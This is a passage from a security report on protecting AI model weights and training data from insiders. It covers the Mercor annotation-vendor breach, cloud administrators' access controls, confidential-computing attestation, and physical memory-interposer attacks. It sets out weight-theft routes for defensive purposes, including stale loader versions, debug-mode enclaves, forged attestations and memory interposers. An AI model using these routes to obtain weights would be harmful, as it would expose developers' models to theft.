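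Even a successful class action might not cost Mercor much. A Cornerstone Research survey found that the largest US data-breach cases between 2018 and 2021 settled for $1 to $5 per person. At that rate, 40,000 people would receive at most $200,000 in total, although smaller cases can pay more per person and people with documented losses sometimes receive more. *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* (Hornstein) reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, overwhelmingly from AI model developers.

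The breach did not put off investors either. They had valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, from July 2026, reported that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach, but listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. Mercor later raised money at the valuation it wanted, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Perhaps developers concluded that they had lost little. They may also have had few other suppliers that could find thousands of doctors, lawyers and engineers at short notice.

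### Why rivals share a vendor, and when they leave

A vendor that works for several developers has information about each one's plans. One successful attack can expose all of them, which makes the vendor a more attractive target. The vendor's staff can also compare projects across developers, which no single developer can do. They may notice, for example, that two clients have started buying the same kind of legal reasoning data.

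Giving the same instructions to more vendors raises the chance of a leak. If each of three vendors independently has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, a developer that gives all three its full instructions has about a 14 percent chance that at least one will leak them. Spreading the work among vendors helps only if each gets a different part, so that each breach reveals less.

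Employees can also take secrets from one vendor to another. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee, alleging that the employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customers before joining Mercor. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. Such documents would describe the needs of AI developers that were not party to the dispute.

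Scale's customers worried more about its ownership than they had about any leak. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Other AI developers reportedly cut ties too, and Data Phoenix says Mercor gained from their departure.

Customers left Scale because Meta might see their data, although there was no public evidence that it had seen any rival's data through Scale. Most of Mercor's customers apparently stayed after an actual theft. This difference makes some sense, because criminals who break in once can be locked out and mainly want money, while a competitor that owns half of a vendor has a lasting interest in what the vendor knows and has the engineers and computers to use it. Customers would also struggle to verify a promise that the two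 companies were keeping their information separate.

Who else a vendor works for may become a more political question. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is seeking Chinese AI developers as customers. Mercor could serve them without sharing any secrets, but American developers would have to trust it to keep their work separate from that of their Chinese competitors.

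### What the controls can and can't prevent

The most direct control is to keep the material off the worker's computer. With a locked-down remote desktop, the files stay on a server and the worker receives only a picture of the screen. The developer can block copying, downloading and printing. This setup would have prevented leaks through open Google Docs links, provided that managers didn't put the instructions elsewhere for convenience. It can't stop anyone from photographing the screen. A supervised office that bans phones could prevent that, but a vendor that hires thousands of specialists to work from home for a few hours a week can't easily bring them all into an office.

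Code names are cheaper and weaker. They hide the customer's name, but workers can still tell from the instructions what the customer wants, and can often guess who the customer is. Business Insider reported that contractors at Scale could sometimes identify the client from the material itself. In November 2025, it named Meta as the customer behind "Musen", a Mercor project with thousands of workers. Code names are probably still worth using, because they make a leaked screenshot harder to interpret.

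Vendors can also split a project so that no worker sees all of it. Katya's project separated writing from reviewing, although several hundred people shared one chat channel. Splitting limits what one dishonest or careless worker can leak, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who gets into the vendor's own systems, which hold all the parts. It can also lower the quality of the work, since someone writing a rubric needs to know what the model is supposed to do with it.

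A vendor can help identify a leaker by giving each worker a copy of a document with slightly different wording. Fifteen places with two possible wordings each produce 32,768 distinct copies, enough for 30,000 workers. But a leaked excerpt that contains only five of those places narrows the search to about 940 people. Two workers can also compare their copies and remove the differences. And the marks only identify the worker whose copy leaked, whose account might have been stolen.

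None of these measures would have stopped the Mercor attackers, who used stolen credentials to reach company systems. The same attack could have worked on a vendor whose annotators were all loyal. Pinning the version of LiteLLM and replacing every exposed credential on the first day, both more ordinary precautions, would have stopped it. Mercor says it now audits the outside software it depends on, changes its credentials regularly and monitors for intrusions around the clock.

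Nevo's case for giving fewer people access applies to annotators too. Data Phoenix reported in 2025 that Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, at an average of $85 an hour. That comes to about $50 a day each, or roughly four hours' work a week. About 3,100 full-time workers could have covered the same hours. If each person had a one in 100,000 chance of leaking something serious, cutting the workforce to that size would lower the chance of at least one leak from 26 percent to 3 percent. The actual gain would be smaller, because each full-time worker would see more, and a developer that needs both surgeons and tax lawyers can't replace one with the other.

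### Monitoring and the data it creates

Screen monitoring lets a vendor check that people are working the hours they claim, and might reveal someone copying confidential material. Vendors also check identities because some workers rent out their accounts or apply under false names. The objection to both practices is that they create a large new store of sensitive data that someone has to protect.

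The lawsuits against Mercor illustrate that objection. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents some of the workers, describes a complaint filed on 21 April. The complaint alleges that Mercor held screenshots from workers' personal devices, taken with monitoring software called Insightful, along with facial biometric data, background checks, and tax and banking details, and that the attackers stole data of these kinds. Bindley reports other claims that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor denies wrongdoing, and the public copy of its breach notice leaves blank the space for what each person lost.

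Workers can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. A screenshot of a personal computer may also show private messages or another employer's documents. The latter is more than a remote possibility, since some people who do this work have full-time jobs elsewhere, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

Developers also have reason to object to screenshots of annotators' work, because each one is a copy of the client's task. Software that took a screenshot every ten minutes would collect about 24 a week from a person working four hours a week, or 720,000 a week from 30,000 such people. A vendor that stored these on its own systems would hold copies of a developer's tasks even if the developer had kept them on its own platform. If the allegation about stolen screenshots is true, this weakens Mercor's reassurance about customers' platforms.

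The objection still allows some monitoring. A developer could record activity only inside a remote desktop that it controls, leaving the rest of the worker's computer unmonitored. It could log unusual events, such as someone opening hundreds of tasks without completing any, and take images only when there is something to investigate. Vendors could also delete identity documents and interview recordings soon after checking them. That would make it harder to re-examine a suspicious application later, but keeping that option doesn't seem worth holding three terabytes of such files.

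### The annotators' side

Annotators complain more about insecure work than about the monitoring. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. The next offer came with an introductory call 45 minutes after signing, on a Sunday evening. When the Musen project ended, Mercor told thousands of people that the project's scope had changed, then offered some of them similar work for less money.

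Annotators' pay varies enormously. An average of $85 an hour is a good rate in most countries, though four hours a week at that rate isn't enough to live on. Annotators who label images in Venezuela or Kenya generally earn far less per hour. Bribes worked on Coinbase's poorly paid support agents, but there is no sign of bribery in any of the annotation leaks described here, so the link between pay and leaking in this industry is still an inference.

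High turnover is a security risk because workers on cancelled projects still remember the instructions, and each new project brings in people the vendor has had little time to check or train. Longer contracts would reduce both risks and give workers more to lose by leaking. They would cost more, because the vendor would have to pay people between projects or persuade developers to plan further ahead.

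Broad secrecy agreements are supposed to compensate for this turnover, but they can also hide the vendor's failings. Most of the workers interviewed alongside Katya asked for false names because they feared retaliation. A worker who finds an open folder of confidential documents may hesitate to report it if the agreement seems to forbid any discussion of the project. An agreement could instead protect the client's instructions and users' data while stating that workers may discuss their pay and conditions. It could also give workers a contact at the developer, since they may not want to report a vendor's mistake to the vendor that decides whether to offer them more work.

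## Can a cloud provider's administrators read a customer's model weights?

AI developers keep finished models on cloud providers' machines, many of them rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On an ordinary cloud server, some of the provider's administrators could technically read the weights. The strongest controls now on sale should prevent any single administrator from doing so, unless that person compromises the hardware or corrupts software that the developer has approved. The developer must still trust the companies that design the hardware, which sometimes include the cloud provider.

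### From storage to the processor

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that weights can stay encrypted in storage and while crossing a network, but a processor needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet practical for large models. The weights must therefore be readable somewhere on a machine that the provider owns.

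A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, and a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most large models.

| Layer | Provider staff who could in principle read the weights | Main barrier | What the developer still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Storage administrators | Encryption, which leaves them with an unreadable file | The cipher, and whoever controls the key |
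| Key management | Administrators of the key service, or anyone who can change its access rules | Keys held outside the provider or inside protected hardware | The key manager's software and rules |
| Host software | Administrators who can log in to the physical machine or alter its hypervisor | A host with no login, or memory that the processor encrypts | The designers of the host and processor |
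| GPU memory | The same administrators, through drivers or debugging tools | A GPU with its own protected mode | The GPU's maker and its built-in software |
| Support tools | Support and repair engineers | Approval, logging and tools with narrow functions | The provider's emergency rules and the completeness of its logs |

A weakness in one layer can defeat the others. For example, encrypting stored weights achieves little if a support engineer can copy the memory of the machine that decrypts them.

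### Who holds the key

Developers commonly encrypt the weights with one key, then encrypt that key with a second one that never leaves a key management service. The service uses the second key on behalf of anyone its rules authorise, so whoever can edit the rules can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon Web Services. The attacker finds the encrypted file, looks up which key protects it and adds themselves to the list of people allowed to decrypt.

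If the key service belongs to the cloud provider, the provider's staff can reach it over the network and in the data centre, and could technically bypass its rules.

A developer can instead keep its keys outside the cloud provider. Google Cloud lets customers use keys held in another company's system, and can supply a reason each time someone uses such a key to decrypt data. But this protects weights mainly while they are in storage. Once a server has loaded the model, refusing further key requests doesn't remove the copy in its memory. The developer also has to secure the outside system, and a failure there could stop its model from loading.

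A third option is to run the key manager inside the protected hardware, so that the key never exists anywhere else. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. Such a key manager is hard to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage, so it may lose its keys when it shuts down.

For the riskiest models, the developer could also keep the key manager disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights. If loading took ten minutes once a week, an attacker could reach the key manager only 0.1 percent of the time. This approach would suit a model that a few servers load occasionally much better than a popular one that starts on new servers all day.

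### Approval and logging of staff access

Cloud companies sometimes need to see customers' data to fix a fault. According to Google Cloud, its staff have no access to this data by default. An engineer who wants access must give a valid reason and sign in with a hardware security key, and another person must approve the request. Customers can also use two optional services. Access Transparency gives them a log of what Google's staff did, and Access Approval requires staff to wait for the customer's consent.

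Google Cloud's customer approval system and its access log both have gaps. During an outage, engineers can reach data without the customer's approval, although the log records it. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the system may approve urgent requests automatically, except for customers on certain plans designed for European data or run with local partners. The log omits access that the law forbids Google to disclose. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, it also omits access by Google's standard automated systems, whose code must first pass a review by several people.

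The exclusion for automated systems may matter most for insider risk. An engineer who opened a customer's files by hand would leave an entry in the log, but one who got a harmful change through code review might not. Google's main defence against such a change is the review itself, which the customer can't observe.

Microsoft's equivalent is Customer Lockbox, which covers virtual machines, storage and its hosted OpenAI service. When an engineer needs a customer's data, Microsoft emails the customer's designated approvers. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. Lockbox doesn't apply to emergencies, to legal demands, or to cases where an engineer sees data by accident, for example while recording network traffic to diagnose a fault. Microsoft says the emergencies are rare and that most don't require access to customer data. The analyst firm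 Directions on Microsoft (2026) listed the same exceptions in April.

These exceptions are understandable, since a customer whose service fails overnight may not want to wait for someone to approve access. Requiring approval can cause delays outside emergencies too. Google Cloud warns that Access Approval may "dramatically" lengthen its response times, and it excludes any resulting disruption from its service guarantees.

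Approval also works only if the approver understands the request. A customer can check that a support ticket exists and that the timing makes sense, but probably can't tell whether the engineer's next command will repair a disk or copy it.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department relied on human supervision of this kind for about a decade. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's computer systems. American staff with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervised the work and were supposed to prevent spying and sabotage, but many lacked the technical skill to do so. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience.

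The escort system grew out of rules on who could handle federal data. According to ProPublica, only US citizens with clearances may access the defence department's most sensitive data, and since 2011 cloud companies selling to the government have had to show how their staff would meet its screening requirements. Microsoft developed the system to satisfy defence officials who were worried about its foreign employees, and the company later won large government contracts. The escorts met the access requirement, but engineers in China still decided what the work involved.

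Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the arrangement. But the security plan that ProPublica obtained mentioned neither the company's operations in China nor foreign engineers. Microsoft declined to comment on those omissions. It had announced in July that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers should "NEVER be allowed" to maintain or access the department's systems, and ordered a review. ProPublica reported that in September the department banned its technology suppliers from using staff based in China on those systems. The department also required suppliers to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers, which implies that some engineers from other countries would continue to do the work.

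Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had also used similar escorts in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for government customers. It declined to say whether it would keep using escorts, or whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the defence work.

ProPublica exposed supervision that offered little protection, but its reporting doesn't show that any of these engineers spied or stole anything. A security clearance is evidence that the escort is loyal, but it doesn't help the escort read code. A malicious command can look much like a routine repair, and an escort who stopped every command they didn't understand would stop most of the work. In practice the escort has to accept the engineer's explanation, so a dishonest engineer could run a malicious command by giving a plausible reason for it.

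A ban based on location removes some of the people most exposed to pressure from the Chinese government but does not close the gap in skill. The new maintenance records could help more if someone with the right expertise reads them. Even then, the reviewer may discover a theft only after it has happened, which is a serious limitation if the stolen file contains model weights.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by having its security guards or contract managers supervise a cloud engineer. It would do better to use a supervisor who could do the repair themselves, and to let the engineer run only commands that such a person has already reviewed. Cloud providers have gone further by removing the general-purpose login.

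### Hosts without an administrator login

AWS's Nitro System, introduced in 2017, moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards, which leaves a very small hypervisor on the main processor. The hosts have no command line or remote login. Staff can only send a fixed set of management requests, such as to start or stop a virtual machine. AWS states that none of these requests can expose customer data, and that even its most privileged operators can't bypass the limits. It has also written the restriction into its service terms.

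AWS commissioned NCC Group, a British security company, to review the design in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, examined seven claims:

- staff can't log in to the host;
- management requests can't reach customer content there;
- staff can't read encrypted storage;
- staff can't read encrypted network traffic;
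- every management request requires authentication and permission;
- the system logs every request;
- hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

The reviewers concluded that the design supported all seven. They found no emergency procedure for switching the protections off, whereas Google's and Microsoft's approval systems have exceptions. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect within a given period, so a malicious operator should do roughly as much damage as a small hardware failure.

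NCC Group's review was narrower than "independent validation" suggests. It relied on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents, with no hands-on testing. It did not cover the hypervisor's code, the software on the cards or the physical security of the data centres. Redford and Kuan explicitly decline to vouch that the system AWS built matches the design they saw. Their report is good evidence that AWS set out to exclude its own staff, but weaker evidence that no mistake gives them access.

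AWS has since tried to close part of that gap with mathematical proof. In 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes computer-checked proofs that one virtual machine's private data can't leak to another party or change without permission. The proofs are 330,000 lines long (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). They cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assume the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

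The engine first became available on machines with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor, but large models run mostly on GPUs or other AI chips. Wilson states that Nitro's confidentiality extends to AI accelerators, but none of the seven claims in the 2023 review mentions them. A developer with weights on AWS's AI chips therefore relies more on AWS's own assurances than a developer with a database on Graviton5 does.

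### How confidential computing releases a key

Confidential computing protects data even from the software that runs the host. It runs a program in a protected area, usually called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The hardware prevents the rest of the machine, including its operating system, from reading the enclave's memory, and switches off debugging tools that could reveal what the program is doing. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running.

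Suppose a developer has encrypted its weights and keeps the key in its own key manager, outside the cloud. It writes a small program, the loader, to decrypt the weights and run the model. It then computes the loader's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. If the hash ends in 7c41, the developer tells the key manager to accept only 7c41. When a cloud server starts, the following happens:

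1. The hardware starts the loader in protected memory and computes its hash.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key stays in protected memory.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the hash and the public key. The host passes it to the key manager.
4. The key manager checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it locks the weights' key with the public key and sends it back.
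5. The loader unlocks the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

Suppose an administrator alters the loader to save the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. The altered loader has a different hash, so the key manager won't release the key. The administrator could run the genuine loader and record its messages, but would capture only an encrypted copy of the key. Resending an old signed statement wouldn't help either, because decrypting the key manager's reply would require a private key that the administrator doesn't have.

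Protecting the main processor isn't enough if the enclave is attached to an ordinary GPU, because the weights are sent to the GPU unencrypted. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 can extend the protection to the GPU, but still depends on a main processor protected by Intel or AMD technology. The loader re-encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, and should first check the GPU's own attestation.

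The choice of hardware also affects which companies a developer has to trust. AWS designs the Nitro hardware and hypervisor, and its system signs the attestation. A developer that relies on Nitro is protected against an individual AWS administrator, but still has to trust AWS as a company. A developer that uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU places much of that trust in the chipmakers instead. This seems better for a developer worried about its cloud provider, especially if that provider sells a competing model, although it adds two companies whose mistakes could expose the weights.

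Nitro also offers enclaves inside a customer's virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to treat the surrounding virtual machine, including the core of its operating system, as a possible attacker. These enclaves are useful against the developer's own administrators and contractors, who are more likely than AWS staff to control the virtual machine.

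### What a rogue administrator can still do

The host carries every message between the loader and the outside world, so the administrator in the example can delay the attestation, cut the connection or switch off the server. They may also be able to delete the encrypted file. Confidential computing doesn't prevent any of this, and the practical defence is to keep copies with another provider.

Administrators can also see when messages pass and roughly how long they are, even though encryption hides what users ask the model. Someone watching for several weeks could estimate demand for the model and notice the launch of a new one. The size of the encrypted file also indicates how many weights the model has, because encryption barely changes the file's length. A two-terabyte file holds about a trillion weights if each takes two bytes. A developer could add dummy traffic and padding, but would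 have to pay for the extra capacity.

Stealing the encrypted file may be worthwhile even without the key. The thief can store it and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher. Weights lose value as better models appear, so this kind of theft is probably a bigger concern for a model with dangerous abilities than for a commercial secret that will be obsolete in two years.

The most serious remaining route is the update process. An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. If an attacker adds malicious code to the loader before the developer computes the hash, the key manager will accept it. The attacker might tamper with the system that compiles the loader or with an outside library that the loader uses. The poisoned versions of LiteLLM that led to the Mercor breach exploited a similar weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend using as little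 outside code as possible. They also suggest that each party compile the published source code separately and check that the results are identical.

Old versions of the loader can also expose the weights. If the developer finds a flaw in the 7c41 loader and releases a replacement, but forgets to remove 7c41 from the key manager's list, an administrator can start the old version, which still produces a valid attestation, and exploit the flaw to obtain the weights. An administrator can also obtain them if the key manager accepts a loader running in debug mode, where the usual protections are off.

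None of these attacks requires physical access to the machine, and a technician who can attach equipment to its memory can attempt others. For SL4 and SL5, RAND therefore recommends protection against physical attacks as well as confidential computing.

### What developers and cloud companies have announced

The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic is a reference design with a list of risks. It doesn't establish that Anthropic runs all its models this way. There is a separate dispute over whether Anthropic's safety policy counts cloud staff as insiders. The paper covers only inference (running a finished model), so a developer could follow it exactly and still leave readable weights on the machines that trained the model. It proposes either training inside protected hardware too or destroying the unencrypted copies immediately after training.

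Google lets paying customers run its Gemini models outside its own data centres. Dell, which supplies some of the servers, says that the models and data remain encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. In April 2026, Cirrascale (2026), a smaller cloud company, announced that customers could run Gemini in its data centres. Another company's staff therefore run machines that hold Google's weights, which is the same problem other developers face when they use Google's cloud. Google's willingness to sell this arrangement suggests that it has some confidence in the protection, though it could also be accepting the risk to win customers.

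Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, has focused on protecting customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere's service uses confidential computing to keep that data from both Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the models so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak anything. Similar releases by other developers would help both cloud customers and model owners, because neither can judge an attestation without knowing what the approved program does.

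The Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE, is an attempt at a common format for the rules. It attaches release conditions to a set of weights so that only approved hardware and software can use them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* presents it as a way for businesses to run a confidential model on their own machines. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips, so it reveals little about how the format would perform in a working data centre.

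Hardware has been an obstacle for the largest models. They are too big for one GPU, so their weights are spread across many chips, and the connections between those chips need protection too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack. VentureBeat called it the first system to provide confidential computing across an entire rack. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reported that OpenAI planned to adopt it at scale in the third quarter of 2026. But a developer can buy the racks without running them in protected mode, and none of these announcements shows that a leading developer protects its main models this way on every cloud it uses.

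### The cost in speed and debugging

Lost speed is becoming a weaker reason to avoid confidential computing. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on protected H100 GPUs. A service that needs 10,000 GPUs would need roughly 420 to 870 more to make up that loss. The extra GPUs would be expensive, but the expense would probably be tolerable for a company protecting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

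The loss shrank as the researchers processed more requests in each batch and gave the model longer inputs. Earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), identified data transfer between the main processor and the GPU as an important source of delay. A larger batch gives the GPU more calculation per transfer, which would explain the pattern. Switching between models is slower in protected mode, so a service that constantly loads different models would slow down more than one that keeps the same model running.

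*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, changes to software and configuration removed most of the slowdown, so protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones. The H100 study tested two fairly small open models on a single GPU, so its figures may not apply to a frontier model spread across a rack.

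Debugging may be the harder problem to solve. When a model crashes or slows down, engineers normally inspect its memory, pause the program or read the chip's performance counters. An enclave blocks these tools because an attacker could use them to extract the weights. Engineers can try to reproduce the fault on an unprotected machine with a less valuable model, but some faults appear only with the real model under real traffic. Even a one-line fix changes the loader's hash, so someone has to review the new version, add it to the key manager's list and remove the old one.

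An engineer under pressure to restore a failed service will be tempted to run the enclave in debug mode and give it the real decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside the enclave too. A developer could reduce the temptation by building the loader to produce error reports that reveal nothing about the weights. It could also keep enough spare servers that an engineer can shut down a faulty one instead of debugging it.

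## What can technicians with physical access to the hardware do?

Anyone who can open a server can take out a drive, replace a part or attach a device. Many of the controls that stop a cloud administrator work through software, so they may have no effect on someone with physical access to the hardware.

Files as large as model weights are hard to send out of a data centre unnoticed, as the IAPS think-tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. But a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, and limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying it out.

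### From delivery to disposal

Many AI developers keep servers in colocation sites, where an operator rents out space, power and cooling for other companies' machines. The table traces one server's path through such a site. Its contents are partly inferred from what each job involves, and an operator's rules may prohibit some of what it lists.

| Stage | Who handles the server | Could copy | Could alter | Could remove |
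|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Assembler, freight company, warehouse staff | Little, because the server is new | Memory, built-in software, added devices | Parts or whole servers |
| Installation | Builder, cabling crew, manufacturer's field engineer | Network layout, initial passwords | Cables, locks, cameras, remote-management settings | Parts |
| Operation | Operator's technicians, guards, electricians, cleaners | Whatever an unencrypted cable or drive carries | Plug in a device; cut power or cooling | Drives that slide out of the front |
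| Repair | Operator's technician, field engineer | Contents of unencrypted drives | Replacement parts, built-in software | The failed part, or a working one reported as failed |
| Return to manufacturer | Courier, repair depot, refurbisher | Data left on drives and circuit boards | Parts that go back into stock | Anything missing from the shipping list |
| Disposal | Removal company, recycler, reseller | Data on any drive that nobody wiped | Destruction records | Drives, for resale |

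Early in a server's life, the main danger is tampering, since the only thing to steal is the hardware. An attacker who adds a device before delivery doesn't need anyone inside the data centre. Once the server is running, a cleaner has no reason to open it but may spend time alone beside it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists planting portable devices separately from direct access to sensitive machines.

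Repair is probably the riskiest stage, because the server has held real data and the technician has a good reason to open it. Repairs are also frequent. Hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). One failed machine can halt a training run that has lasted weeks. A technician could therefore sabotage a run and pass the damage off as an ordinary fault, although regularly saved copies of the model would limit how much work the developer lost.

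Parts that leave the building after a repair can also expose data. A GPU's main memory loses its contents without power, so a returned GPU should contain no weights. A failed drive is riskier because it may not respond to an erase command, but a specialist could still recover its data. Manufacturers often want failed parts back under warranty, though some sell an option to keep the drives. A developer that declines this option to save money should make sure every drive is encrypted.

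### Cheap devices that defeat memory encryption

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and the rest of the machine.

KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses a circuit board installed inside the server. The board cost less than €50. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it behaves normally when the server starts, so it passes the startup checks, and that the attacker switches it to malicious behaviour later. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace, which presumably means no trace in the server's records, since anyone who opened the case could still see the board.

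A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the equipment for WireTap, an attack on Intel SGX, from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Researchers from the same universities then extended the method to newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000, which is within the budget RAND gives amateurs at its lowest security level.

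DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Hardware tested | Device cost | What failed | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Under €50 | SGX no longer kept memory secret; SEV-SNP attestation no longer proved what was running | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |
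| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Researchers extracted the key that signs SGX attestations | Intel: outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Researchers forged SGX and TDX attestations, took secret keys from an SEV-SNP machine, and passed Nvidia's GPU checks without protection | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |

All three attacks work because these processors produce the same scrambled result each time they encrypt the same data at the same memory address. An observer can learn to recognise repeated values without breaking the cipher. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the result with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some security so that the server version could protect up to a terabyte.

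A software update can't fix this, because the encryption happens in the processor's circuits. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption engine in current processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic, and notes that Intel discontinued the more resistant design partly because it was slow.

### What "outside the threat model" means for a customer

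Intel and AMD treat physical attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM as outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to resist. Intel says in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that the research doesn't change its position. AMD gives the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and says it plans no fix. It gives a similar reply to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

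The vendors have a fair point, since they had already published these limits and designed the server products for data centres whose operators keep strangers away from the machines. But many customers bought confidential computing so that they would not have to trust the operator. For them, excluding physical attacks removes much of the benefit.

AMD sometimes patches such flaws. In December 2025 it released updates for a different weakness that also required physical access, though it acknowledged in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notice that this one was outside the threat model too. AMD probably patched it because this one could be fixed in software.

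Forging an attestation is more dangerous than reading one server's memory, because a developer's key manager checks attestations before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Someone who has extracted the signing key from one genuine Intel processor, even one from another data centre, can sign an attestation for an unprotected machine. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key manager, but a corrupt cloud administrator might have both.

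A developer can respond by accepting attestations only from specific processors that it knows are in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues describe this approach and say that some blockchain projects are adopting it. It stops an attacker from using a processor bought elsewhere, but the encryption still depends on the trustworthiness of the people who can touch the listed machines. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers think an attacker would need only brief physical access, and they include data-centre technicians among the possible attackers.

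A cleaner still couldn't steal a model with just a €50 device. The attack in TEE.fail also involved control of the server's operating system, and AMD describes the Battering RAM attacker as having both privileged access and access to the motherboard. A technician might need an administrator's help, or permission to restart the server with diagnostic software. Large models also run mostly in GPU memory, which manufacturers build into the same package as the chip, leaving no memory slot for this kind of device. The attack on Nvidia's protection worked because the GPU relies on the main processor to confirm that the rest of the machine can be trusted.

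The researchers demonstrated the attacks on equipment they controlled, and none reported a theft from an AI developer. Their results are strong evidence that memory encryption can't replace a trustworthy technician, but they give little indication of how often technicians attempt such attacks.

### Morgan Stanley's retired drives

The best-documented failure with retired hardware involved no special device. In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business $35 million for failing to protect the data of about 15 million customers. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

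Morgan Stanley hired a removal company with no experience of destroying data to retire thousands of hard drives and servers. The company sold thousands of the devices, some with customer data still on them, to another business, and they later appeared on an internet auction site. In 2017 an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of the drives emailed Morgan Stanley to say that they still contained its data. The bank recovered some of the devices but not the vast majority.

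The Commission also found that Morgan Stanley had lost track of 42 servers during a separate programme to replace equipment in its branches. The equipment could encrypt its data, but the bank had left this feature off for years.

The removal company seems to have wanted to resell the hardware, not obtain the data. The bank would probably have caught the problem early if it had hired a qualified firm, matched each serial number to a destruction record and spot-checked a few drives. If it had also encrypted the drives and destroyed the keys, the missing ones would have been nearly harmless.

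A retired drive from an AI developer could cause more lasting damage, since it might hold an entire model. But developers know their weights are valuable, so the bigger worry may be drives they have forgotten, such as those from a test server that once held a copy of the weights or from a partner's data centre.

### What MA-5 asks for

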